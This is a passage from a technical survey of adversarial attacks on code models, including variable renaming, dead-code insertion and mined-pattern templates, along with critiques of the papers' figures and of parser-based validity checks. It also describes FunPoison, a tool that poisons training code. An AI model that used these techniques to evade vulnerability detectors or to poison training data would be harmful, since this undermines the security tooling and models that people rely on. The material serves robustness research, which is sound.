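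ALERT is a black-box method in that it never reads the target model's weights. But its filler model is the same pre-trained model that the target was fine-tuned from (CodeBERT for one set of targets and GraphCodeBERT for the other). Someone testing an unknown commercial system wouldn't know which pre-trained model it was built on, and the experiments don't show how well ALERT works with an unrelated filler.

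### CodeAttack: replacing any token

ALERT attacks classifiers, which output a label, whereas *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) attacks models that write code or prose. Its three tasks are translation between C# and Java, repair of faulty Java functions, and summarisation. CodeAttack can change keywords, operators and constants as well as names, but it changes only one occurrence at a time, so it doesn't rename variables in the sense used so far.

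CodeAttack starts by ranking the program's tokens. It hides each token $x_i$ in turn and measures the change in the target model's output scores, where $o_t$ is the score of the correct output token at step *t* with the full program, and $o'_t$ is the score with $x_i$ hidden:

$$I_{x_i} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} o_t - \sum_{t=1}^{q} o'_t$$

The two sums can have different lengths, *n* and *q*, so a token may get a high score partly because hiding it makes the output shorter.

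CodeAttack then masks the most influential tokens and takes CodeBERT's 50 most probable replacements for each. It splits each suggestion with a tokeniser made for code and sorts the parts into keywords, identifiers, arguments (numbers and strings) and operators. A replacement *s* for a token *v* has to satisfy two constraints:

$$|Op(v)| - 1 \;\le\; |Op(s)| \;\le\; |Op(v)| + 1$$

$$C(v) = C(s) \quad\text{and}\quad |C(v)| = |C(s)|$$

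$Op$ denotes the operators, and the replacement may have one more or one fewer operator than the original. $C$ denotes the class of the other parts, which must stay the same in kind and number, so a keyword must replace a keyword and an identifier must replace an identifier. CodeAttack may change up to 40% of the tokens, and the edited program as a whole must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original.

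The comparison was with two methods designed for English. TextFooler uses synonyms, and BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a BERT model. These are the results for translation from C# to Java with CodeT5 as the target:

| Method | Success rate | Average queries | Average tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 28.29% | 95 | 2.90 |
| BERT-Attack | 75.83% | 164 | 5.28 |
| CodeAttack | 89.3% | 37 | 2.55 |

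The English methods were weak competition. In one C# function, TextFooler replaced `public override void` with "audiences revoked canceling".

An attack counts as a success here if it lowers the output's quality enough, and the average drop was moderate. Jha and Reddy measured translations with CodeBLEU, which scores generated code against a reference version on a scale up to 100. CodeT5's score fell from 73.99 to 61.72, about a sixth. The 37 queries reported for the whole attack also look too few to include the ranking step. The average C# function in the dataset has 46 tokens, so hiding each one once would take about 46 queries.

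The constraints let broken code through because they count a bracket as an operator. Take the closing bracket in this line of C#:

```csharp
if (msgB < 0) {
```

The bracket is one operator. Deleting it leaves none, which the first constraint allows, and the second has nothing to compare because neither version contains a name, keyword or constant. One of CodeAttack's published outputs, `if (msgB < 0 {`, is missing a bracket in this way. The constraints don't catch this because they check only the token and its replacement, and whether a bracket is needed depends on its partner elsewhere in the program. They also allow one operator to be swapped for another. In another output, the start of a loop changed from `int j = 0` to `int j > 0`, which isn't a legal declaration, and the next `j` became `jj`, a variable that doesn't exist.

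Three annotators checked the edited code by hand and found it syntactically correct 70% of the time for C#, 60% for Java and 76.19% for Python, higher than for either of the English methods. Jha and Reddy describe the samples as 60 programs for all three languages, but 76.19% matches 16 out of 21 and no whole number out of 60, so the 60 were probably split into about 20 per language. A result of 60% on 20 programs is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%, so the differences between the languages may be due to chance. Even so, a large share of the edits would clearly fail a parse check.

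Jha and Reddy reply that they target the natural channel. The models under test don't compile their input, so a missing bracket is like a typing error in English, and a human reader can still understand the code. Their annotators rated the edited code 4.14 out of 5 for how well they could understand it. Jha and Reddy also concede that a model could avoid these examples by compiling or running the code first.

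This defence is reasonable if the question is how a model handles half-typed or slightly damaged code, which a programming assistant sees all the time. The results are much weaker evidence that models misread working programs, because many of the edits change what the program does, while the score compares the new translation with a reference translation of the *original* program. If the input contains `jj`, a faithful translation contains `jj` too and loses points for it, so part of the measured drop comes from the target model translating its input correctly.

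The figures also don't fully support Jha and Reddy's claim that CodeT5 is comparatively robust on all three tasks. They attribute this robustness to a training task in which CodeT5 recovers names hidden throughout a function and so learns to work without them. CodeT5 lost the least in translation from C# to Java, 12 points against 17 for CodeBERT and 28 for GraphCodeBERT. But in the opposite direction, CodeAttack's success rate was highest against CodeT5, at 94.8%, compared with 91.1% and 90.8% for the other two. CodeT5 also lost the most on Python summaries, where its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 20.36 to 7.97.

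CodeBERT-Attack (2023) is made for code, unlike the similarly named BERT-Attack. Like ALERT, it masks parts of the program to find where the target model is vulnerable, then takes replacements from CodeBERT. It attacked models that classify programs by what they do and models that detect code clones.

### RNNS: finding names instead of generating them

Plausible names can also come from public code, which contains a huge number that programmers have already chosen. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents RNNS, a method that searches a large collection of these names. Each candidate is already a complete, legal name, whatever its length, so RNNS doesn't have to choose how many masked slots to fill or assemble a name from pieces.

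RNNS does use a masked language model, but only to place the names in a space where it can search. An encoder, *E*, trained by masked prediction on public code, turns each name into a list of numbers, and names with similar lists count as neighbours. RNNS tries a batch of neighbours on the target model and keeps the one that most lowers the confidence in the right answer. It then moves further in the direction that helped:

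$$\Delta \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Delta + \alpha\,\big(E(\text{current}) - E(\text{previous})\big)$$

$$\text{next search point} = E(\text{current}) + \Delta$$

With α set to 0.2, each new step contributes a fifth of the direction and the accumulated earlier steps contribute the rest. The next batch is the 60 names closest to the new search point. RNNS runs up to six rounds for each variable. Each name must have a cosine similarity to the original above 0.85 and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters.

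RNNS chooses which variable to change first by trying 16 short preset names in place of each one and measuring how much the target model's probabilities vary. This avoids the odd placeholder that ALERT uses.

In tests on six tasks with three target models each, RNNS had a higher success rate than ALERT and MHM in all 18 cases. It used the fewest queries in only eight, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that it is also more efficient in all cases is overstated.

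Their figures become more informative next to those from the ALERT experiments, where MHM had to use ALERT's pool of natural names. In the newer tests it drew on its own dictionary. These are the success rates against CodeBERT:

| Method | Names from | Vulnerabilities | Clones | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT, as first reported | filler model | 53.62% | 27.79% | 35.78% |
| ALERT, in the RNNS tests | filler model | 52.29% | 28.67% | 34.98% |
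| MHM, in the ALERT tests | ALERT's pool | 35.66% | 20.05% | 19.27% |
| MHM, in the RNNS tests | its own dictionary | 50.51% | 39.66% | 64.70% |
| RNNS | real code | 69.18% | 46.50% | 73.39% |

The two sets of results for ALERT nearly agree, which suggests that the experiments are similar enough to compare. MHM did far better with its own dictionary, and it outperformed ALERT on clone detection and authorship attribution. So ALERT's advantage in the original comparison depended on both methods using the same natural names. The choice of names matters at least as much as the search, and keeping the names natural lowers the success rate considerably.

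RNNS's limits also lower its success rate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the caps on similarity and length, the rate rose for every task and model. They report that the largest gain was 8.35 percentage points, but their table shows the rate for CodeBERT on the authorship task rising from 73.39% to 91.74%, a gain of 18.35 points.

How natural the RNNS edits look is less certain. Against CodeBERT, a successful attack changed 3.5 variables on average, compared with about 5.6 for both ALERT and MHM, and the new names were close in length to the old ones. In one Java program, RNNS only had to rename `b` to `h`. But unlike the ALERT researchers, Zhang and colleagues didn't ask programmers to rate the names. RNNS looks for names that resemble the old one and never checks whether they suit the surrounding code, so a name that made sense in its original project may be out of place in the new one.

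## How are new statements inserted as templates and filled in?

ALERT and RNNS rename a program's existing variables. A tool that adds whole statements has more freedom, but must also choose what kind of statement to add and where. CARROT chooses from only a few empty constructions, such as `if(false);`. In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues present GraphCodeAttack, which derives the structure of its statements from the target model's predictions and uses a filler model to supply the wording. It looks for structures that tend to occur with one prediction, then inserts them as dead code into programs that received a different prediction.

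### Finding structures that go with an answer

If a vulnerability detector flags most functions that contain a comparison inside an `if` inside a loop, adding such a loop to an unflagged function might change the detector's prediction. To find structures like this, GraphCodeAttack runs the target model on a large set of programs, parses them, and searches their syntax trees for fragments that occur mainly in programs with one particular prediction. It uses the model's predictions rather than the true labels because the aim is to find patterns in those predictions, including mistaken ones.

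Such a fragment, called a pattern, records the types of some nodes and how they connect, but not the names or operators. The pattern above matches the loop in `total` and would also match a loop that searches a list of passwords.

The search method is gSpan-CORK. Thoma, Cheng and colleagues, in *Near-optimal supervised feature selection among frequent subgraphs*, developed it for sorting graphs into two classes, such as toxic and harmless molecules. The gSpan part generates the patterns and the CORK part scores them. Suppose that a pattern *P* occurs in $n_0$ programs of class 0 and $n_1$ programs of class 1, and is missing from $m_0$ and $m_1$ programs. Its score is

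$$q(\{P\}) = -\,(m_0\, m_1 + n_0\, n_1)$$

To see what this measures, pair every program in class 0 with every program in class 1. The pattern tells the two apart if only one of them contains it. The score counts the pairs where it fails, with a minus sign so that higher is better. With ten programs in each class, there are 100 pairs:

| Programs that contain the pattern | Pairs where both lack it | Pairs where both have it | Score |
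|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in class 0, 8 in class 1 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 1 × 8 = 8 | −26 |
| 5 in class 0, 5 in class 1 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | −50 |
| none in class 0, all 10 in class 1 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 0 |
| all 10 in both classes | 0 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 |

Syntax trees contain far too many patterns to score them all, so the search starts with small patterns and extends them one edge at a time. A larger pattern can occur only in programs that contain the smaller one, which limits how well an extension can score. For example, an extension of the pattern that scores −26 would at best disappear from class 0 and stay in all eight programs of class 1, for a score of −(10 × 2), or −20. If the search has already found a pattern that scores −15, it can skip every extension of this one.

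One pattern is rarely enough, so CORK also scores sets of patterns. A set's score is minus the number of pairs that none of its patterns separates. Suppose a second pattern, *Q*, occurs only in the two class 1 programs that lack *P*. *Q* scores −80 on its own, but *P* and *Q* together leave only eight pairs unseparated, so the set scores −8. The search repeatedly adds the pattern that raises the score most and stops when no pattern raises it. Thoma and colleagues prove that this greedy method separates at least 63% as many pairs as the best possible set of the same size.

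The formula in the GraphCodeAttack paper adds up the scores of individual patterns, which would give *P* and *Q* together −106. An extra pattern could never raise this sum, so a search that maximised it would gain nothing by picking a second one. Since Nguyen and colleagues describe their method as gSpan-CORK, the formula is probably a mistake in the write-up.

Authorship attribution has 66 classes, one for each programmer, and GraphCodeAttack splits it into 66 searches, each comparing one author with all the others. The training set has 528 files, so each search has only about eight files from the one author.

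The mining stage uses the target model's training programs, without their labels. For vulnerability prediction, it requires 21,854 functions and the same number of queries before the first attack begins. GraphCodeAttack counts as a black-box method, but someone testing a commercial system would seldom have the target model's training data. The experiments don't show how well the mining works on programs from other sources.

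### From pattern to template

A pattern must be filled in before it becomes code. One example in the paper is an operation with a string on its left. The pattern doesn't specify the operator, the contents of the string or the right-hand side.

GraphCodeAttack fills in part of this by going back to programs where the pattern occurs. Suppose that one of them contains `"Total: " + name`. The tool can keep the plus sign and the quotation marks, and replace the undetermined parts with slots:

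```
"[MASK]" + [MASK]
```

The fixed text comes from code that parsed, so the filled template will parse too if each slot receives text of the right grammatical kind. The filler model may supply the wrong kind, so the tool still has to check that the result parses.

### Choosing the place

To decide where to insert a template, GraphCodeAttack deletes each statement in turn and measures how far the target model's confidence falls. For a program *s*, a statement *a* and the model's current answer *c*, the importance of the statement is

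$$\Delta P(s, a) = P_c(s) - P_c(s \setminus a)$$

where $s \setminus a$ is the program without that statement. Suppose that a model attributes `total` to its true author with a confidence of 0.90. With invented figures, the measurements might be:

| Deleted statement | Confidence without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| `result = 0` | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| `result += price` | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| `return result` | 0.86 | 0.04 |

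The tool would then insert the new code next to `result = 0`. In the paper's Python example, the most important statement is `f = sys.stdin`, and inserting an `if` statement beside it changes the model's prediction.

The shortened programs don't need to work. Without `result = 0`, `total` would crash, but the target model reads the code without running it. Each measurement takes one query, so a function with thirty statements needs thirty queries before the tool inserts anything.

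Unlike ALERT's importance score, this score doesn't depend on a placeholder, but it tends to be higher for long statements, since removing a whole loop takes away more text than removing one line. It is also only a rough guide to where an insertion will work, because it measures how much the model relies on a statement, while the attack leaves that statement in place and adds something beside it. The paper doesn't compare the chosen positions with random ones, which would show whether the score improves the attack enough to justify the extra queries.

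### Choosing the template

Trying every template at the chosen place would take many more queries. GraphCodeAttack avoids this by training a decision tree to imitate the target model. The tree's only information about a program is which of the mined patterns it contains. For the twenty programs above, the tree might be:

```
contains P?
├── yes: class 1 (8 programs)
└── no: contains Q?
    ├── yes: class 1 (2 programs)
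    └── no: class 0 (9 programs)
```

Each number is the count of programs on a path that received the answer at the path's end. The tree misclassifies the twentieth program, the one in class 0 that contains *P*.

Now take a new program that the target model puts in class 0 and that contains neither pattern. Adding *P* would move it to a path with eight programs of class 1 behind it, and adding *Q* would move it to a path with two. The tool divides these counts by the total number of programs, which gives 0.4 for *P* and 0.1 for *Q*, and chooses *P*. In symbols, the score of a missing pattern $P_i$, for a program with the current answer *y*, is

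$$\text{score}(P_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi} SP_\pi \cdot \mathbb{1}[c_\pi \neq y]$$

Here π is a path through the tree, $c_\pi$ is the answer at its end, $SP_\pi$ is the number of programs supporting that answer, and *n* is the total number of programs. The sum must cover only paths that the program would match if $P_i$ were added. The printed formula omits this restriction, without which every pattern would get the same score.

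The paper calls this score an approximate probability that the pattern will change the prediction, but it mostly reflects how common the pattern is among programs with a different answer. If vulnerable functions tend to contain long loops, the tree will give loops a high score even if the target model's prediction depends only on the function calls inside them. The method also can't remove patterns, so a program will be harder to attack when its prediction depends on code it already contains.

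After each insertion, GraphCodeAttack queries the target model and keeps the combination of place and pattern that lowers the model's confidence most. If the model's answer hasn't changed, GraphCodeAttack inserts another pattern, for up to about ten rounds.

### Keeping the new code from running

GraphCodeAttack adds the structure in a way that keeps it from affecting the program. If the template has a condition, the tool joins that condition to a constant false, so in C `[MASK]` becomes `false && ([MASK])`. It puts any other template inside a block that never runs.

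Here is a template for an `if` statement after insertion into `total`, with the condition written as Python requires:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    result = 0
    if False and ([MASK]):
        [MASK]
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            result += price
    return result
```

The filler model might put `limit` in the first slot and `return` in the second. The function still gives the same answers because the condition is always false. Python doesn't evaluate the part after `and`, so a function call in the first slot wouldn't run.

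The parentheses also matter, because without them a filled condition such as `false && a || b` would mean `(false && a) || b`, which is true whenever `b` is. Joining the conditions also helps in Java, whose compiler rejects `while (false)` but accepts `while (false && (x))` when `x` is an ordinary variable, because it doesn't detect that the whole condition is always false.

But a false condition doesn't stop everything in a statement from running. Nguyen and colleagues list `for` loops among the templates whose conditions they change. In C and Java, the first part of a `for` loop runs once before the program looks at the condition. Suppose that a C version of `total` receives this loop just before its last line:

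```c
for (result = 0; false && (limit); limit++) { }
```

The loop's body never runs, but `result` becomes 0, so the function returns 0 for any list of prices. An inserted `if` with an `else` has a similar problem, since the `else` branch would always run. Python's `for` loops have no condition to change. Putting all such templates inside a dead block would solve this, and the code may well do so, but the rule in the paper doesn't require it.

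### Filling the slots and checking the result

The filler models are versions of CodeBERT trained specifically on Python, Java or C. Each takes the whole program as input, with the template in place, so it tends to fill the gaps with variables from the surrounding code. The same template can therefore produce different text in every program, which makes it harder to filter out than CARROT's fixed constructions. A filter could still look for conditions that start with `false &&`.

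GraphCodeAttack then parses the filled program with Tree-sitter, which adds an ERROR node wherever the code doesn't fit the grammar. If the tree contains an ERROR node, the tool fills the slots again, up to five times, and then gives up on that candidate. Only programs that pass go to the target model, so a bad fill takes time but uses no queries.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the parser rejected a fill, and the retries make it hard to infer from the results how good the filler model is at writing grammatical code. If half of all fills failed, independently of one another, the first attempt and all five retries would fail for only 1.6% of candidates. Even if nine out of ten fills failed, nearly half the candidates would end up with a fill that parses. Retrying helps only if the tool samples from the filler model's suggestions or tries the next one on the list, because the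 model gives the same probabilities each time it sees the same text.

### Success rates

Nguyen and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT models that the ALERT researchers published, on the same three tasks. They set a limit of 2,000 steps, as in the ALERT experiments, and stopped each run of GraphCodeAttack after 100 seconds because the attack must run two models at once. They averaged the results over three runs.

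| Task | Target model | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | CodeBERT | 61.2% | 48.5% | 33.7% |
| Authorship | GraphCodeBERT | 84.1% | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| Vulnerabilities | CodeBERT | 77.4% | 62.0% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerabilities | GraphCodeBERT | 79.9% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Clones | CodeBERT | 40.1% | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| Clones | GraphCodeBERT | 5.3% | 10.2% | 8.0% |

GraphCodeAttack did best in five of the six cases. The ALERT baseline looks sound, since its rates are close to those its researchers reported. The CARROT figures depend more on the work of Nguyen and colleagues, who had to extend the tool to other programming languages.

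The paper reports average relative improvements of 30.6% over CARROT and 33.1% over ALERT. Averaged over the six cases, GraphCodeAttack has a success rate of about 58%, compared with about 44% for each of the others, a difference of about 14 percentage points.

The results behind this average also vary widely. Against GraphCodeBERT on vulnerabilities, the lead over ALERT was only 3 points. On authorship, it was more than 20 points for both models, but the test set has only 132 files, of which each model classified about 119 correctly, so one file changes the success rate by nearly a point. The 23-point lead over ALERT on GraphCodeBERT is too large to be explained by chance results on a few files, but the 13-point lead over CARROT on CodeBERT is less certain.

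On clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, GraphCodeAttack succeeded about half as often as CARROT. The paper calls this comparable performance, which overstates the result. It suggests that renaming works better against GraphCodeBERT because that model focuses especially on variables and the flow of data between them. That explanation fits the results for authorship and vulnerability prediction, where both renaming methods did better against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT, but not for clone detection, where ALERT's success rate fell from 27.3% against CodeBERT to 8.0% against GraphCodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT seems harder to fool on clone detection with any of the three methods, and the paper doesn't establish why.

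### How much the edits add

Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask programmers whether the edits looked natural. They instead counted the tokens that each method added or changed, and divided by the length of the program. They reason that a smaller change is harder to notice. These are the averages, with the change as a share of the program in brackets:

| Task | Target model | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT | ALERT |
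|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | CodeBERT | 90 (13.6%) | 114 (24.0%) | 152 (14.2%) |
| Authorship | GraphCodeBERT | 113 (13.6%) | 129 (26.0%) | 326 (34.4%) |
| Vulnerabilities | CodeBERT | 56 (57.0%) | 107 (13.6%) | 136 (13.0%) |
| Vulnerabilities | GraphCodeBERT | 62 (46.3%) | 113 (21.5%) | 159 (12.1%) |
| Clones | CodeBERT | 98 (25.5%) | 89 (10.3%) | 70 (11.2%) |
| Clones | GraphCodeBERT | 41 (3.0%) | 171 (23.4%) | 153 (26.4%) |

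For clone detection, the text of the paper gives different figures from the table, with 125 tokens (14.6%) for CodeBERT and 124 tokens (14.4%) for GraphCodeBERT. The GraphCodeBERT number is three times the one in the table. One set may come from an earlier run, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The paper also states that GraphCodeAttack changes fewer tokens than the other methods on all tasks. This is wrong for CodeBERT on clone detection with either set of figures, since GraphCodeAttack's 98 and 125 are both higher than CARROT's 89 and ALERT's 70.

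For vulnerability prediction, GraphCodeAttack changed the fewest tokens but by far the largest share of the code. An insertion takes about the same number of tokens in any function, so it can make up a large part of a short one. Renaming changes every occurrence of a variable, so the number of changed tokens grows with the program's length.

Neither measure is a good substitute for asking people. Renaming a variable that occurs forty times changes forty tokens, but a reader might see nothing odd about the new name. A single `if (false && (limit))` adds only a few tokens, but a reviewer would probably ask what it was for. Nguyen and colleagues contrast their aim of making more complex edits with ALERT's emphasis on naturalness.

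### What caused the improvement?

GraphCodeAttack differs from its two competitors in several ways at once. ALERT only renames variables. CARROT can insert dead code, but Nguyen and colleagues used a version that only renames at random, on the grounds that it works best against models like CodeBERT. So the experiment compares inserting code with renaming, and its result could come from any of these sources:

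- adding statements at all, whatever they contain
- choosing structures that go with a different answer
- letting a language model write the details
- placing the new code beside important statements

The paper attributes its results mainly to the mined patterns, but it also offers a simpler explanation, that inserting varied code gives the attack more options than changing names does. If that is the main reason, a tool might do just as well with random structures from other programs, without the mining, the decision tree or the thousands of queries beforehand.

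CARROT's random insertion of dead code, which the paper mentions, would have been a useful comparison. If it had done as well as GraphCodeAttack, neither the mined patterns nor the filler model would have mattered much. Testing the same filler model with randomly chosen patterns, and the mined patterns with random names in their slots, would separate the effects of the patterns and the filler model. AdVulCode would be another useful comparison because it changes the structure of a program without mining patterns from the target model. As Chen and colleagues describe it, AdVulCode rewrites statements by fixed rules and uses a tree search to choose among them.

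Nguyen and colleagues examined which patterns appeared most often in successful attacks. One control-flow pattern (a structure such as an `if` or a loop) appeared in 98.7% of successful attacks against CodeBERT on authorship. On vulnerability prediction, the two most common patterns appeared in 86.4% and 80.7%. The researchers conclude that CodeBERT is more sensitive to control flow and GraphCodeBERT to calculations with variables, which would suit GraphCodeBERT's design.

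These counts are weak evidence for the patterns' effect. The decision tree may recommend the same pattern for most programs, in which case that pattern would also be common in failed attacks, for which the paper gives no figures. The contrast between the two models also depends on inconsistent labels. The table lists patterns E and K as control flow only when they succeed against CodeBERT, but as both control flow and variables when they succeed against GraphCodeBERT. If the second label is right, the two patterns most common in successful attacks on CodeBERT for vulnerability prediction also involve variables.

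### Templates with a larger filler

Later methods either use language models that can write whole lines or take whole statements from existing code. They have different aims from GraphCodeAttack, but they also require a choice about how much of the inserted code to fix in advance.

*Train in Vain* (2026) presents FunPoison, a tool that adds statements to a collection of code to make it less useful to anyone who trains a model on it without permission. These statements are almost entirely fixed in advance. They come from real projects, so they often refer to variables or libraries that the receiving program lacks, a problem GraphCodeAttack avoids by leaving slots. FunPoison splits the project code into individual statements and adds whatever each one needs to compile on its own, such as imports, declarations and minimal stand-ins for missing parts. It replaces the original variable names only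 when they clash with names in the receiving program.

This preparation checks that each template compiles instead of checking that each fill parses. The compile check is stricter, and the tool can do the work once and reuse the result. The statements also look like ordinary code because programmers wrote them. However, they are less likely to suit the surrounding program, because no filler model takes that program as input. FunPoison draws the statements at random from a large collection because a small set of repeated fragments would be easier to find and remove.

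At the other extreme, *CodeMorph* (2025) specifies only the kind of change, as one of 26 behaviour-preserving transformations, and lets a language model write the code. It rewrites benchmark programs that a model may have seen during training, so that memory helps less. The samples came from The Stack, a public dataset on which StarCoder, the model under test, was trained. In a first trial on one Python program and one Go program, the rewriting model produced varied changes that were more complex than a simple rule would make. The trial shows that such changes are possible, but two programs are too few to show how often the rewritten version still behaves the same way.

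*CodeCrash* (2025) reverses the order of work, with a language model writing the templates and an ordinary program filling them in. The researchers had GPT-4o write misleading comments about variables, with a gap for the variable's name, such as a claim that `{variable}` has no effect on the result. They selected suitable comments, which a program then inserts with the right names. These templates need no retries, because any variable name fits the gap and a one-line comment doesn't affect how the code runs. A person can also read the whole list before using it, which would be impractical if a model wrote new text for every program.

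CodeCrash also inserts useless code, with dead branches that are harder to spot than `if(false);`. One Python example contains the loop `while Var_1 != Var_1`, which never starts because the variable holds a string and a string always equals itself. Other inserted code defines functions that contain endless loops, but the program never calls them. The target model has to predict the program's output, so it needs to recognise that the inserted code has no effect.

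*On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024) uses a prompt as its template. A language model receives a programming problem and instructions to return it unchanged with one to three lines added at the end. The target models, which include Code Llama and GPT-4o, then have to solve the extended problem. Adding whole lines allows much more varied edits than filling in a single token, but it makes it harder to tell whether a wrong answer is the target model's fault. The added lines are supposed to be "ambiguous or misleading statements", and an ambiguous line can change what the problem appears to require, so a model that interprets the line sensibly and follows it may still fail the original tests.

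## What does a parser check prove, and what does it miss?

A parse check proves that the edited text fits the grammar the parser uses. That rules out the most obvious damage, and it takes milliseconds, so a tool that lets a language model write code can run it on every candidate. It doesn't prove that the program compiles or that it still does what it did before. Some parsers return a tree for any text, so getting a tree from them doesn't even prove that the text fits the grammar.

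### Parsers that tolerate errors

GraphCodeAttack's check uses Tree-sitter, a parser found in many text editors. An editor has to colour code while somebody is still typing it, when it usually contains syntax errors. Tree-sitter therefore continues past an error by finding a small repair, building a tree for the repaired text and marking where the error occurred.

Tree-sitter's *Query Syntax* describes two ways the parser marks errors. The parser puts text it doesn't recognise in an ERROR node. If the text would parse with one more token, the parser can insert that token as a MISSING node, as long as this gives the tree with the lowest error cost. A MISSING node looks like an ordinary token but has no width because nothing in the file corresponds to it.

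Suppose that a C version of `total` lacks its first semicolon:

```c
int result = 0
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
```

The cheapest repair is to add the semicolon, so the start of the tree looks roughly like this:

```
declaration
├── int
├── result = 0
└── ;   (MISSING)
```

A search for ERROR nodes doesn't find the missing semicolon. The Tree-sitter documentation confirms that such a search doesn't capture missing nodes, and it gives a separate query for this one, `(MISSING ";")`. According to its paper, GraphCodeAttack refills the slots when the tree contains an ERROR node. A tool that follows this rule exactly as written can accept a program without a semicolon.

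Tree-sitter also has an error flag that covers a whole tree. *treesitter.txt*, a help file for the editor Neovim, which uses Tree-sitter, describes `has_error()` as a check for whether a node is a syntax error or contains any. Tree-sitter computes this flag from an error cost that inserted tokens increase, so checking the flag at the root of the tree catches inserted tokens as well as syntax errors.

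A parser check can also raise false alarms. Tree-sitter doesn't run the C preprocessor, so a macro that stands for half a statement can produce an ERROR node in code that compiles. A tool that discards every program with an ERROR node will reject every edit to that code, including harmless ones. It should also parse the original and count only the new errors.

### Parsing, compiling and running

Clang, a widely used C compiler, also continues after a syntax error so that it can report several at once, but the compilation still fails. If the text parses, Clang then looks up every name and checks every type.

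In Python, `ast.parse` stops once it has a syntax tree, while `compile` goes on to produce bytecode, the instructions that the interpreter runs. Neither repairs the code. According to the Python manual, `ast.parse` does no scoping checks, so it accepts a `return` outside a function. Python developer Terry Reedy explained in the issue *Syntax error reported on compile(...), but not on compile(..., ast.PyCF_ONLY_AST)* (2017) that a few syntax rules were impossible or awkward to write in the restricted kind of grammar Python then used, so the developers put them in the compiler instead. Python has since moved to a more flexible parser, but Reedy (2021) confirmed on the same issue that `break`, `continue`, `yield` and `return` each still parse on their own.

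Here is what happens when a tool inserts various lines just before the `return` in `total`:

| Inserted line | `ast.parse` | `compile` | `total([3, 8], 5)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if False and (limit: result = 0` | rejects | rejects | can't run |
| `if False and (limit): break` | accepts | rejects | can't run |
| `if False and (limit): result = 0` | accepts | accepts | 3 |
| `if False and (limits): result = 0` | accepts | accepts | 3 |
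| `if False and (result > 0) or (limit > 0): result = 0` | accepts | accepts | 0 |
| `if False: yield` | accepts | accepts | a generator object |

The `break` fails because the inserted line comes after the loop, and only the compiler checks for that. The undeclared name `limits` causes no error because Python never evaluates what follows `False and`. In C or Java, an undeclared name would stop compilation. The last two lines pass both checks but stop the function from working correctly.

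In Java, whether a dead loop compiles can depend on how the filler model completes it. The compiler rejects a loop that never runs, such as `while (false)`, only if the condition is a constant. If the model completes `while (false && ([MASK]))` with a variable called `done`, the loop compiles. If it fills in `true`, the whole condition is a constant, and the compiler rejects the loop. Both versions parse. An `if` with the same condition compiles either way, because Java's designers wanted programmers to be able to switch off debugging code with a constant.

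### A fill that closes the bracket early

The line that makes `total` return 0 comes from an ordinary template:

```python
    if False and ([MASK]): result = 0
    return result
```

The fill is `result > 0) or (limit > 0`. Its first bracket closes the one in the template, and its last bracket opens a new one for the template to close:

```python
    if False and (result > 0) or (limit > 0): result = 0
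    return result
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so `False` now disables only the first comparison. The limit is 5, so the second comparison is true, and the supposedly dead assignment sets the sum to 0. A masked model that puts one token in each slot would need several slots to write this, but a model that can fill a slot with text of any length, such as CodeT5, could do it with one. SQL injection exploits the same weakness when a quotation mark typed into a web form closes a string early and the rest of the entry becomes part of the command. A template with a slot inside quotation marks also has this problem.

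The argument for replacing subtrees doesn't cover this fill. It requires the new text to come from a single symbol of the grammar, and no symbol produces `result > 0) or (limit > 0`. The remedy is to require that the fill be exactly one subtree of the expected type. In Python, a tool could check a condition like this:

1. Parse the fill on its own as an expression. The fill above fails at once because its brackets don't match.
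2. Parse the template with a dummy name in the slot, then put the fill's tree where the dummy was.
3. Parse the filled text and check that this gives the same tree. Python 3.14 added a function for such comparisons, `ast.compare`.

The third step is needed because a fill can be a valid expression on its own but no longer parse as a single expression inside the template. This happens with `result > 0 or limit > 0` when the template has no brackets around its slot. `False` guards the whole fill in the tree from step 2 but only `result > 0` in the tree of the actual text, so the trees don't match and the tool can reject the fill.

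### Dead code that still changes the function

Some dead code does damage even when it stays properly inside its slot. Python treats a function as a generator, which hands out values one at a time, if the word `yield` appears anywhere in its body as code. The `yield` doesn't have to run:

```python
    if False:
        yield
    return result
```

With these lines in place, `total([3, 8], 5)` returns a generator object instead of a sum, and none of the body runs until the caller requests a value from that object. The subtree test doesn't help, because `yield` is a complete statement that a filler model could propose for a single slot.

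Assignments have a similar effect. If a function assigns to a name anywhere in its body, Python treats the name as local throughout the function, unless a declaration says otherwise. Take a version of `total` that reads its limit from outside:

```python
limit = 5

def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            result += price
    if False:
        limit = 0
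    return result
```

Before the edit, `total([3, 8])` returned 3. Now it crashes at `price < limit`, three lines above the assignment, because the local variable `limit` has no value yet. `compile` accepts the function. `total([])` still returns 0 because the comparison never runs on an empty list, so a test with an empty list would miss the error.

A tool can avoid both problems by checking the inserted subtree. The check should reject `yield` and allow assignments only to names that are already local or that the function doesn't otherwise use. Imports, loop variables and nested function definitions count as assignments. C and Java don't need this check, because a variable's scope depends on where it is declared.

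### How far retries help

When a fill fails the check, the obvious response is to try again. If each draw is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five draws is valid is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

| Chance that one draw is valid | Chance that at least one of five is |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 50% | 97% |

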